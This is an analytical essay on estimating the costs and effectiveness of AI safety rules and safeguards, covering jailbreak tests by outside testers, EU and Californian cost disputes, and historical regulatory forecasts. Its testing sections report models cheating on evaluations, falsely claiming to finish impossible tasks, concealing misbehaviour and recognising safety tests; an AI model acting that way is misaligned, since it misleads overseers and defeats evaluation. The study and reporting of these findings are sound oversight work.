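The safeguards change only p(t). If an attacker needs time t to make a certain amount of progress with an unprotected model, and a further time e to evade the safeguards, they reach the same point after t + e. Some attackers will have given up by then. The developer calculates and compares the losses with no AI model, with an unprotected model and with a protected model.

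Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker using an unprotected model has no chance of success before ten weeks of work and a 10% chance after that. Four attempts a year last at least ten weeks, and a success would cause $1.25 billion of damage. The expected loss is then 4 × 10% × $1.25 billion, or $500 million a year, as in the first section's example. Tests show that evading a classifier takes another ten weeks. If only one of the four attackers would carry on for 20 weeks, the expected loss falls to $125 million a year and r is 75%, but if three would, it falls only to $375 million and r is 25%.

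The test result is the same in both cases, but if the classifier costs $250 million a year, it has a net benefit of $125 million in the first and a net loss of $125 million in the second. The decision depends on how patient a handful of unknown people are, which no test of the classifier can measure.

Clymer and colleagues get this number, along with a and D, by surveying experts on the threat. In their example safety case, the evidence listed for the model's parameters and assumptions is "expert assessment". They describe their work as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but say this is generally better than no model.

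One of their remedies is to choose cautious values, though they warn that too much caution would burden companies with false alarms. A developer who wants to show that risk is below a limit can reasonably use a low value for r, because the true risk is then probably lower than the estimate. But a regulator who used that value in a cost-benefit analysis would make the measure seem less worthwhile than it is. The regulator needs the most likely value of r and a range around it.

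Another assumption of the model is that a safeguard only slows the attacker down, but there is some evidence that it does more. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two methods of getting past the older classifiers affected the guarded AI model's abilities. Its accuracy on a set of very hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and to 49% with the other. An attacker who gets through may therefore receive worse help than the unprotected AI model would give, which would make r higher than the value calculated from time alone.

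Attackers can also switch to another company's model, which has the opposite effect. The research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under the same conditions to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to get past each one's safeguards reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the cost was more than a hundred times higher for the most secure model than for the least secure. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak (a method that works on nearly any forbidden request) for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were less secure. If one of these weaker models is capable enough for the attacker's purpose, further strengthening the strongest safeguards prevents very little harm. The r of one company's measure therefore depends on what its competitors do, and a rule that covers all of them could have a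 much higher r than the same measure at a single company.

Effectiveness also changes after release, because many more people start looking for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues simulated safeguards that suddenly stopped working completely. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because a novice needs a long time to do anything dangerous, and the developer had promised to react within one month. A repair would come too late for a harm that takes only a few requests, and they leave that problem open.

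### What outside testers found

Most of the evidence so far comes from developers. Outside bodies have examined several safeguards since 2025, usually by agreement with the company.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from helping with cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's system card for the model, the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't check whether the final version worked because the copy it received had a configuration fault. The Decoder, a news site, reported the same facts.

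In the next paragraph of the system card, OpenAI reports that the final version blocked every serious failure that its other outside testers had found and verified. This is compatible with UK AISI's result, because it covers only known failures from other tests, and UK AISI had shown that a skilled team could find a new one in less than a day. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that the safeguards reduced the risk sufficiently. A regulator who had read only that conclusion would have had far more confidence in the safeguards than UK AISI's test supports.

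An earlier case went more smoothly. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had been testing its products and safeguards. According to a summary of the announcement, *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), CAISI demonstrated an attack that worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The summary also reports that UK AISI had been testing the safeguards against biological misuse since May, using non-public tools and specially configured versions, with roughly weekly meetings.

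That access helped the testers find failures that an ordinary attacker would have struggled to reproduce. Finding such failures helps with repairing a safeguard, but counting them to estimate r overstates what criminals could do. A count from testers with too little access understates it. A regulator who compares two outside tests needs to know what each team could see.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has also reviewed developers' arguments. In October 2025, it reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sabotaging people's work in ways that could lead to catastrophe (METR, 2025). It later reviewed the corresponding report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Both times METR saw the unredacted text, so it knew what Anthropic had left out of the public version.

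METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but disagreed with parts of the argument. It found several supporting claims weak without more analysis, and it had noticed some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which suggested that there might be more. METR also said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. These weaknesses in the argument would matter if Anthropic used the same reasons again for a more capable model.

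UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that, for some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as those of another model released six months earlier. The UK government's summary describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. But the institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested.

Outside tests also go out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their systems. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when these stop being true. They also want auditors to choose their own criteria, which would exclude a test that used only requests supplied by the developer. Today's best practice reaches the first of their four proposed levels of assurance,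 where auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. An auditor could rule out significant deception only at the fourth level, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

### One model and three results

Even when a competent outside tester does the measuring, the result can depend on the choice of method. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizon measures capability rather than the strength of a safeguard, but capability largely determines which safety measures a model needs.

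In some tasks the model cheated by exploiting faults in the test or using prohibited methods. METR detected this more often than with any public model it had tested in the same way, and then had to decide how to score those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
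| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Scoring cheating as a failure seems right, because a model that cheats hasn't done the task. But the resulting figure could be too low, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly, and the ability to exploit a badly guarded system is itself dangerous. Leaving out the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, even though this option seems neutral.

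METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from the long-term trend and other test scores that the model was not far beyond other leading models. OpenAI had supplied those scores, so METR's judgement relied partly on the developer's data.

METR's agreement with OpenAI limited its independence too. OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a version without some of the usual restrictions, and the model's unedited reasoning. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published account. METR understood this as a check for trade secrets and didn't change its conclusions in response. It still tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information.

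An estimator with no financial interest can thus produce figures from the same test runs that differ by a factor of 24 or more. If METR had published only one of these figures, a regulator couldn't have known how much it depended on the scoring.

### Why tests say little about rare disasters

Tests are worst at measuring the harms that governments worry about most. Suppose a safeguard blocks all 200,000 attacks in a test. By a statistical rule of thumb, when there are no failures in n trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/n at 95% confidence, which here is about 1 in 67,000. If real attackers make 100,000 serious attempts a year, the test result is compatible with 1.5 successes a year. To lower that limit to one success a century, the developer would need 30 million test attacks without a failure, all of them similar to the attacks that real people will make.

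Experience also accumulates slowly. In the first section's example, a classifier cut the annual chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.6%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would then be 94% with the classifier and 90% without it, so a regulator would learn almost nothing from such a decade about whether the measure worked. A few weeks without incidents, like those METR took into account for Opus 4.6, provide even less evidence about rare catastrophes. They provide more evidence about smaller incidents, which would probably have shown up by then if they were common.

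Because a catastrophe may never appear in the data, an estimator can try to extrapolate from more common events, such as blocked attempts and minor misuse. This method begins to fail as events get rarer. OpenAI can check forecast rates of a few violations per 100,000 answers against real traffic, but the errors already grow for the rarer kinds of violation. The extrapolation also assumes that minor and catastrophic misuse have the same causes, which is doubtful if the most capable attackers are the most likely to get past the safeguard.

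The tests are still useful. If testers find a universal jailbreak within six hours, that is strong evidence that the safeguard is weak, though finding no flaws is much weaker evidence that the safeguard works well.

### What happens when a model recognises a test

Using test results to predict how a model will behave in everyday use assumes that it behaves the same way in both, which has become harder to assume. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, checked models' written reasoning for signs that they had recognised a safety test. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI reports that Apollo found clear signs in 22.1% of GPT-5.5 samples, up from 17.3% for a version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for a version of GPT-5.3 Codex. The trade publication Forkast reports a figure of 41.1% for GPT-6 Astra when it was set to reason at length, though this may not be directly comparable with the other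 figures.

Tests can understate misbehaviour if a model recognises them and behaves better as a result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tests, but recognises 41% of them and behaves perfectly in those. All the misbehaviour then comes from the other 59%, so the rate in everyday use would be about 1.7%, which is a tolerable error. But a model could recognise a test without mentioning it. If it recognised 95% of the tests, the same 1% would correspond to 20% in everyday use.

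It isn't clear how often models behave differently because they recognise a test. One of Apollo's tests gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly on purpose, but it answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. In 52% of those samples, the model showed signs of knowing that it was in a test, so the score may not be evidence of honesty. A model that recognises many of its tests can evidently still fail some of them badly. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

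The problem is smaller for a classifier that runs as a separate program than for training the model to behave well, because the classifier can stop an answer whether or not the guarded model has noticed the test. In their safety case, Clymer and colleagues still argue that the model behaves the same in the test as in use. In 2025 they could support this partly because models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. An estimator who relies on that today would have to check it again for each new model.

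METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. METR could become more worried if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. A falling count of incidents could therefore mean that a safety measure is working or that the monitoring has stopped working. METR thinks a test before release can't show which, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

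## What happened when AI rules were costed?

Officials in Europe and the United States have published cost estimates for several AI rules, and critics have disputed most of them. The estimates mainly cover staff time, documents and certification, which are easier to price than a classifier's overhead or a refused request. They contain very little about effectiveness. In the best-known dispute, both sides used the same cost per AI system but disagreed about how many systems would incur it.

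### How 17% became €31 billion

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its main requirements would apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that decides which students a school admits. The Commission had hired CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone to estimate what the requirements would cost. The Commission stood to gain from a low estimate because it wanted its proposal to pass. But Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, published their figures in enough detail for anyone to redo the calculation.

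The researchers started with a hypothetical AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. The Commission was considering five requirements, covering training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy. For each one, the researchers listed the tasks involved and used standard tables from the German statistical office to estimate how long they would take. The tasks came to 343 hours a year, or €10,977 at €32 an hour. A fifth of an extra employee's time added €12,800, security testing €5,000, and extra data €500. The total was €29,277, or 17.2% of the development cost.

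This estimate could be too low. Most experts at one of the study's workshops thought €32 an hour was unrealistic for AI staff, and at twice that wage the total would be about €53,000, or 31%. Renda and colleagues also left out outside lawyers and consultants, and put no price on the time a company spends waiting for certification.

To get from one system to the whole European Union, they used forecasts of the AI market. Their method amounts to this formula:

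total cost = I × 0.172 × s × (1 − b)

*I* is spending on AI, *s* is the share of systems that the rule covers, and *b*, the baseline, is the share of the required work that companies would do anyway. *I* was €182 billion for 2021 to 2025 in one market forecast and €79 billion in another.

Renda and colleagues assumed that s was 10%, while acknowledging that nobody knew the actual proportion. They had no measurement of b either. They took an index of how heavily each industry uses data, assumed that the IT industry could avoid half the cost, and gave other industries deductions in proportion to their scores. They also assumed that the other industries would gradually catch up, which raised the average deduction from about 9% in 2021 to 36% in 2025.

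Later in 2021, Mueller claimed in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller was an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). The news site Tech Monitor describes ITIF as a pro-industry think tank, and the preprint *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* calls the Center a "high-profile US lobbyist". By either description, the Center would gain from a high estimate.

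In September 2021, the think tank CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*, suggesting that Mueller had probably multiplied the 17% by the higher forecast of all AI investment. The arithmetic is consistent with this, since 17.2% of €182 billion is €31.3 billion. CEPS objected that the main requirements would apply only to high-risk systems, and that the full 17% would apply only to companies that met none of the requirements already.

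The study's yearly figures make it possible to rework the five-year total under each assumption.

| Systems covered | Existing practice deducted? | Total, higher market forecast | Total, lower market forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | €31.3 billion | €13.6 billion |
| All | Yes | €24.2 billion | €10.4 billion |
| 35% | No | €11.0 billion | €4.8 billion |
| 35% | Yes | €8.5 billion | €3.6 billion |
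| 10% | No | €3.1 billion | €1.4 billion |
| 10% | Yes | €2.4 billion | €1.0 billion |

With the higher market forecast, CEPS's two corrections reduce the total by a factor of 13. The correction for coverage divides it by 10, and the correction for the baseline divides it by only 1.3. The choice of market forecast, which neither correction addresses, affects the total more than the baseline correction does.

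The 35% in the table comes from Mueller's answer to his critics. He told Tech Monitor that the Commission had chosen 10% "arbitrarily", that the sectors in the high-risk category made up as much as 35% of the European economy, and that regulators could add to the list later. He was right that 10% was an assumption. The Commission expected between 5% and 15%, which would put the total between €1.2 billion and €3.6 billion. But 35% is probably much too high, because the proposal lists particular uses within each sector. A university's timetabling software, for example, wouldn't count as high-risk just because it is used in education. Even if 35% were correct, the total would be €11 billion, about a third of Mueller's headline figure.

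Mueller had a better argument about the baseline. He said there was less need for the law if companies already did much of the required work. Existing practice does have to be subtracted from r as well as C, as in the first section's example. The Commission answered that safety and fundamental rights couldn't depend on companies' goodwill. Both points can be true. A company that does none of the work faces the full 17%, but the rule would also prevent the most harm there.

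CEPS's preferred figure was also incomplete. Its reply referred readers to the compliance costs at 10% coverage, but the original study also estimated what companies would pay to have their systems certified. Certification adds €2.0 billion over the five years, bringing the total to €4.4 billion.

### The small firm that would pay €400,000

A second figure from the same study had a similar history. Mueller writes in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* that a typical small or mid-sized company that deployed a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000. Most of this was for a quality management system, the documented procedures a company uses to control how it designs and checks its products.

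Renda and colleagues had estimated that setting up such a system and getting a first product certified would cost between €193,000 and €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance. Nearly all of these numbers came from two interviews with Koen Cobbaert, a health software expert at Philips. His estimates were for a company with 100 employees launching one medical device. The researchers showed them to a workshop, where six of the 11 respondents thought they were the most realistic. Philips would have to comply with the Act, but a large firm that already has such a system could also gain from a rule that costs its smaller rivals more, so Philips could have reason to either support or oppose the rule.

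CEPS complained that the original numbers were different and that Mueller had probably added €330,000 and €71,400 together. He may well have, but the study also adds them, giving €401,450 as the highest first-year cost for a company of 100 people. The real problem is the word "typical", because the figure is a maximum for a company that has no quality management system. The requirement also applies only to companies that provide high-risk systems, whereas Mueller's press release referred to companies that deploy them.

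For a company of 50 people, the study's cost range is €216,000 to €319,000 without an existing quality system and €159,000 to €202,000 with one. The second range is probably too high, because it includes €62,400 a year for someone to look after the quality system, which companies with such a system already pay for, according to the study itself. Without that item, the range falls to between €97,000 and €140,000.

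In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’*, Mueller says his figure takes the quality management system into account. That is true of the €400,000, but it can't be true of the €31 billion if he calculated it as CEPS thinks, because 17.2% of AI spending already makes up the whole amount, leaving nothing for that system. He also says the debate depends on what fraction of systems will count as high-risk, which is close to what CEPS had argued.

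Politicians and journalists kept using both numbers. Axel Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, combined the €400,000 with an average turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%, and concluded that profits would fall by 40%. But €10 million is the upper limit in the Center's definition of a small business, so it is an odd choice for an average. Most of the €400,000 is also a one-off payment, and on Voss's assumptions the yearly cost after that would be about 7% of profits. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, which cites a document from September 2025, still has the larger number in its headline four years after CEPS's correction.

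That article's references also contain two newer industry estimates. The German AI Association, which represents AI companies, put the annual cost at €300,000, with more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. Over five years that would be €1.5 million, compared with at most €687,000 for Cobbaert's company of 100 people. The estimates seem to differ mainly because the association counts certification as a yearly expense, while the 2021 study counts most of it once. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, based its estimate on a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, and updated a compliance cost from 2014. The Commission didn't propose the AI Act until 2021, so an estimate derived from a 2014 figure can't be a costing of the Act's own requirements.

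### California and Britain

California's new privacy rules require companies to assess the risks of some uses of personal data and to let consumers opt out of automated decisions about matters such as loans, housing and jobs. The state commissioned an impact assessment from economists at Berkeley Economic Advising and Research and California State University. The economists were outsiders, but their client was the government that wanted the rules. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, describes their method and objects to parts of it. He works at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation.

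The economists estimated first-year costs of $2.0 billion for cybersecurity audits, $835 million for the rules on automated decisions, $369 million for general updates to the privacy rules and $207 million for risk assessments. The total is about $3.4 billion. More than half of that is for security audits, and only the automated-decision rules, about a quarter, are mainly about AI, so the total is not a good measure of the cost of AI regulation.

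For automated decisions, the economists assumed that each business would need 240 to 360 hours of a programmer's time at $91.14 an hour. They didn't know how many of the 52,326 businesses under California's privacy law would be affected, so they calculated the cost for 25%, 50% and 100% of them and took the average. The total ranges from $286 million, if 25% of the businesses need 240 hours each, to $1.7 billion, if all of them need 360. The share of businesses affected changes the total by a factor of four, and the number of hours changes it by a factor of 1.5.

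The economists said they based the hours on their own understanding of the "regulatory delta", the difference between what the rules require and what businesses already do. They had considered existing practice, but an outsider can't tell what they assumed about it. The 120 hours for a risk assessment came from conversations with people in the industry.

Rinehart objects to averaging the three guesses of 25%, 50% and 100%, because there is no particular reason to think that their mean, 58%, is the best estimate. This criticism seems right. He would rather assume that all 52,326 businesses must comply, because every covered business will have to eventually. But the scenarios describe how many businesses the provisions cover, and some businesses presumably don't use software to make important decisions about people.

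He also argues that small companies would have to hire contractors. He uses a market rate of $395 an hour for the programming work, more than four times the official wage. With that rate, full coverage and an average of 300 hours, the first-year cost of the automated-decision rules rises from $835 million to $6.2 billion.

His ten-year totals contain what looks like a calculation error. Using the state's figures, he puts the cost of the automated-decision rules at $18 billion to $28 billion and the risk assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion. But the automated-decision rules cost $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million in each of the next nine, which adds up to $2.0 billion to $3.1 billion, even without discounting. For risk assessments, the sum is $0.5 billion to $0.8 billion. All of his totals are about 9.16 times what they should be, which is what ten yearly payments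 of 1 are worth at his discount rate of 2%. He seems to have added up ten years of costs and then counted that whole sum in every year. Because he published his inputs, readers can find the mistake and correct it.

The British estimate in the first section also depends heavily on coverage. Its assumptions imply that about 2,600 AI businesses and 43,000 businesses that only use AI would act, so the second group makes up 94% of the total. If 20% of the businesses using AI acted instead of 10%, the number of businesses with costs would almost double, while an error of the same size in the share of AI businesses would barely change it.

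The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* criticises the European study for calculating only compliance costs. Such an estimate leaves out how much of the cost companies pass on to consumers, whether small firms suffer more, and any effect on public trust.

### Five thousand hours

Under an executive order by President Biden, the US Commerce Department proposed that companies with very large AI models or computing clusters report to it every quarter. It expected the rule to affect between zero and 15 companies and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Rinehart reports that the US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association all said this estimate was significantly too low. The last two are technology trade associations, and some of their members might have had to file the reports.

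Rinehart quotes no alternative figure from the three associations, but he does quote one from Peko Wan, who heads a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency. She thought companies could face costs of $570,000 to $815,500 a year. If she meant the cost per company, and staff cost $100 an hour, her lower figure implies 5,700 hours a year per company, which is more than the department expected for the entire industry. The department didn't convert its hours into dollars or, in Rinehart's account, explain how it arrived at them, so readers can't tell where the two estimates diverge.

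Rinehart uses 333 hours per company as the official estimate, which is 5,000 hours divided by 15 companies. But 15 was the maximum number of companies, and with five, the same total would be 1,000 hours each.

The sum at stake was also small. At $100 an hour, the department's estimate comes to $500,000 a year for the whole industry. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, the cost would be $5 million, less than the $9 million that a single developer might spend on computing for the cheapest classifier in the second section.

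### Language models as estimators

Rinehart wanted a check on the official figures that didn't rely on industry or government. He asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to play a compliance officer at a regulated company and estimate the hours needed for each rule.

| Task | Official hours | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessment, first year | 120 | 90 to 250 | 400 to 580 |
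| California risk assessment, later years | 18 to 36 | 40 to 150 | 150 to 240 |
| California automated decisions, first year | 240 to 360 | 80 to 300 | 450 to 730 |
| Commerce Department reports, first year | 333 | 280 | 1,140 and 380 |

He concludes that the models consistently predicted much higher costs than the official sources, which suggests that officials systematically underestimate them. All three models gave higher numbers for the later years. But for the first year, ChatGPT's lowest estimate is below the official figure for every rule, and its highest estimate for the automated-decisions rule is below the top of the official range. On the Commerce Department's rule, Claude's answer is four times ChatGPT's and would match the official total if the rule applied to four or five companies instead of 15.

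Even where the three models agree, this is weak evidence, because their answers are less independent than three surveys of different companies would be. The models learned from overlapping text, which probably includes many complaints that official estimates are too low, and all three received the same role to play. If that text or the role makes one model's answer too high, it probably affects the others in the same way.

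Nobody has shown that the models can do this task, either. Rinehart took the idea from a 2024 study by Park and colleagues, who used language models to simulate 1,052 real people. They had interviewed each person, so they could compare the simulated answers with the real ones, but Rinehart's simulated compliance officers had no real counterparts. A better test would be to have the models estimate the hours for older rules where someone later measured them, using rules obscure enough that the measurements weren't in the models' training data.

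The estimates also involve a possible conflict of interest, because the companies that make the three models, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, might have had to file the Commerce Department's reports. Nothing suggests that this affected the answers. Rinehart, who published the full conversations, calls the estimates "heroic" and treats them as a gut check.

His dollar totals overstate the gap. He reports that Claude and Grok put the ten-year cost of risk assessments at $47 billion to $74 billion, ten times the official figure. But he applies the models' hours to all 52,326 businesses, while the official figure is an average over the three scenarios. With equal coverage, the gap is about sixfold. His ten-year sums also appear to contain an error, which affects both sides of the comparison and so leaves the ratio unchanged. Without the error, the models' hours imply $5 billion to $8 billion over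 ten years.

### Where the gaps came from

Each of these gaps is a product of several factors. In the table, "coverage" means how many systems or companies the estimator included.

| Estimates compared | Total gap | Due to coverage | Due to baseline | Due to other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act over five years: €2.4 billion and €31.3 billion | 13 times | 10 times | 1.3 times | None |
| California automated decisions, first year: $835 million and $6.2 billion | 7.4 times | 1.7 times | None | 4.3 times, from hourly pay |
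| California risk assessments, first year: $207 million and $1.2–1.7 billion (Claude and Grok) | 6 to 8 times | 1.7 times | Unclear | 3.3 to 4.8 times, from hours |
| Commerce Department, hours per company: 333 and 1,140 (Claude) | 3.4 times | Anything up to the whole gap | Unclear | The rest |

Coverage explains nearly all of the European gap but much less of the Californian ones, where pay and hours matter more. The baseline seems unimportant partly because so few of the estimates include one. Without a baseline, a model's estimate of 500 hours for a risk assessment doesn't show how many of those hours the company would have spent anyway.

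A regulator can work out most of this without a developer's accounts. It can estimate coverage from the text of the law and a survey of companies, and look up rates of pay. Only the hours and the baseline depend mainly on what companies know about themselves. In 2021, though, the text of the AI Act was still under negotiation, so even an independent estimator could only have given a separate total for each possible definition of high risk.

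### A threshold that nobody has priced

The most recent dispute is only about coverage. In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft AI safety bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* says the company confirmed that the bill contained proposals it had published earlier in the year. The bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish information about them and pay for or otherwise accept independent evaluation.

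The draft treats a model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Today's leading models take about 10²⁷, a hundred times the threshold. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On November 30, he argued that large companies could absorb the costs more easily than small ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports no estimate from him of those costs.

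Sacks's objection about start-ups would be much weaker if the draft bill kept a second condition from the June framework on which Anthropic based it. The framework covers only developers that train very large models and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A start-up with $10 million in revenue and a modest research budget would be exempt, however much computing it used. The draft is private, but 24/7 Wall St. describes it as broad enough to include much smaller companies.

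Suppose, with invented numbers, that testing and reporting cost each company $3 million a year, that 150 companies train models above the threshold, and that eight of those companies also meet the revenue condition. The bill would cost companies $24 million a year with the revenue condition and $450 million without it. The $3 million would be 0.6% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 30% for one that earns $10 million, so the bill would burden small companies as Sacks describes if it covered them. Anthropic would have to comply either way. It could gain from a rule that also burdened smaller rivals, and investors in those rivals would gain from a narrower one.

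The word "eventually" in Sacks's objection also matters, because if computing gets cheaper, more companies each year will be able to afford 10²⁵ operations, and the cost of a fixed threshold will grow without any change in the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warned that rules triggered by a model's characteristics may quickly go out of date, and that a regulator might struggle to keep updating them. They proposed instead to regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful models. This would also make the rule easier to cost, because an estimator could list the companies by name.

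Delay may be the larger expense. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a powerful new model to build its successor. He also said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. So Anthropic is one of the few organisations that could estimate the cost of such a wait from experience, but Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes no figure from him.

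## How far have cost estimates missed in other industries?

Most of the AI rules in the previous section are too new for anyone to have measured their costs. Pollution and workplace safety rules are much older, and researchers have compared regulators' advance estimates with later measurements for a few dozen of them. Regulators overestimated the total cost far more often than they underestimated it. This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because several of the rules also achieved less than planned, and because estimates that are right on average can still be too high in most cases.

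### Twenty-five rules

The best-known comparison is *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* by Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999). They found 25 rules that had both a cost estimate from a regulatory agency and a fairly detailed later study, usually by an academic or independent analyst. Ten of the rules came from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), eight from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), four from California and three from other countries.

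For each rule, they checked the forecasts of pollution reduction, cost per unit of reduction, and total cost. They called a forecast accurate if the later figure fell within the agency's own margin of error or within 25% of a single-number forecast.

| Forecast | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution removed | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
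| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

The paper's abstract reports that six total-cost estimates were too low, but according to its table and text, only two were, and the six were unit-cost estimates. The journal version by Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) covers 28 rules. Total-cost estimates were too high for 14 of them and too low for three.

In the paper's rule-by-rule appendix, six of the two US federal agencies' 18 unit cost estimates were too high, six were too low and six were accurate. Their estimates of total cost were too high mainly because the agencies expected the rules to remove more pollution than the rules did.

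### A lower cost for less protection

OSHA's consultant expected three steel firms to spend about $91 million complying with the agency's 1976 rule on coke ovens. A later survey found that they had spent only $5–7 million. A major reason for the low spending was that the firms hadn't fully complied, so the gap overstates the consultant's error.

OSHA also expected companies to spend $150 million on equipment to reduce lead in workplace air. By 1994 they had spent about $20 million, because they mostly relied on hygiene and protective gear for workers. The gear protected people, but the air still contained more lead than the rule allowed. For asbestos, OSHA's consultant roughly doubled the estimated cost of reaching the limit by assuming that workers were exposed to much more asbestos than they were.

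This kind of error affects both C and r in the first section's formula. Suppose a rule requires classifiers that would cost $100 million a year and prevent $200 million of expected loss, but half of the industry ignores it. The cost falls to $50 million and the prevented loss to $100 million, so the net benefit falls from $100 million to $50 million. A reviewer who checked only the cost would report that the regulator had overestimated it by a factor of two. The reviewer would report the same thing if everyone had complied and classifiers had turned out to be half as expensive, but the net benefit would then have risen to $150 million.

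Of the 12 rules in the appendix whose total cost the agencies overestimated, only five delivered roughly the expected reduction, or more, at a lower unit cost. For another six, the agency had also overestimated how much pollution the rule would remove. The twelfth rule banned the pesticide dinoseb, which the EPA expected to cost peanut farmers about $70 million in the first year. The agency then let farmers in several states use another pesticide, paraquat, which cost less than dinoseb but also harmed the environment.

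Whether an estimate was too high can depend on which figure a reviewer checks. Harrington and colleagues give an invented example in which a regulator expects 100 plants to spend $200,000 each to cut their emissions from 100 units a day to 25. The total is $20 million to remove 7,500 units a day. Suppose there are actually 200 plants, and each spends $100,000 to cut its emissions from 50 units a day to 25. The total cost is still $20 million, but the cost per plant is half the forecast. The rule removes only 5,000 units a day, so the cost per unit is $4,000, compared with a forecast of about $2,670.

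Forecasts of benefits have also been poor. Resources for the Future, the research institute where Harrington and colleagues worked, later commissioned a series of case studies of past rules. According to an article from the Cato Institute, which is generally critical of regulation, agencies had overestimated the benefits by at least 25% in 10 of 22 cases, underestimated them in six and been fairly accurate in six. The article also describes a study of six OSHA rules, all of which prevented fewer deaths than forecast. OSHA had predicted that one of them, on electrical work, would prevent 97 of 235 deaths a year, but the researchers could find a baseline of only about 135.

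### Why unit costs came in lower

When unit costs were lower than forecast, the usual explanation is that companies found cheaper methods, as Anthropic did with its classifiers. OSHA's technical consultant estimated that a 1974 limit on vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, would cost a total of $1 billion. Within a year of the rule, a company was selling a new process that removed much more of the gas during production, and the industry spent $228–278 million in the end.

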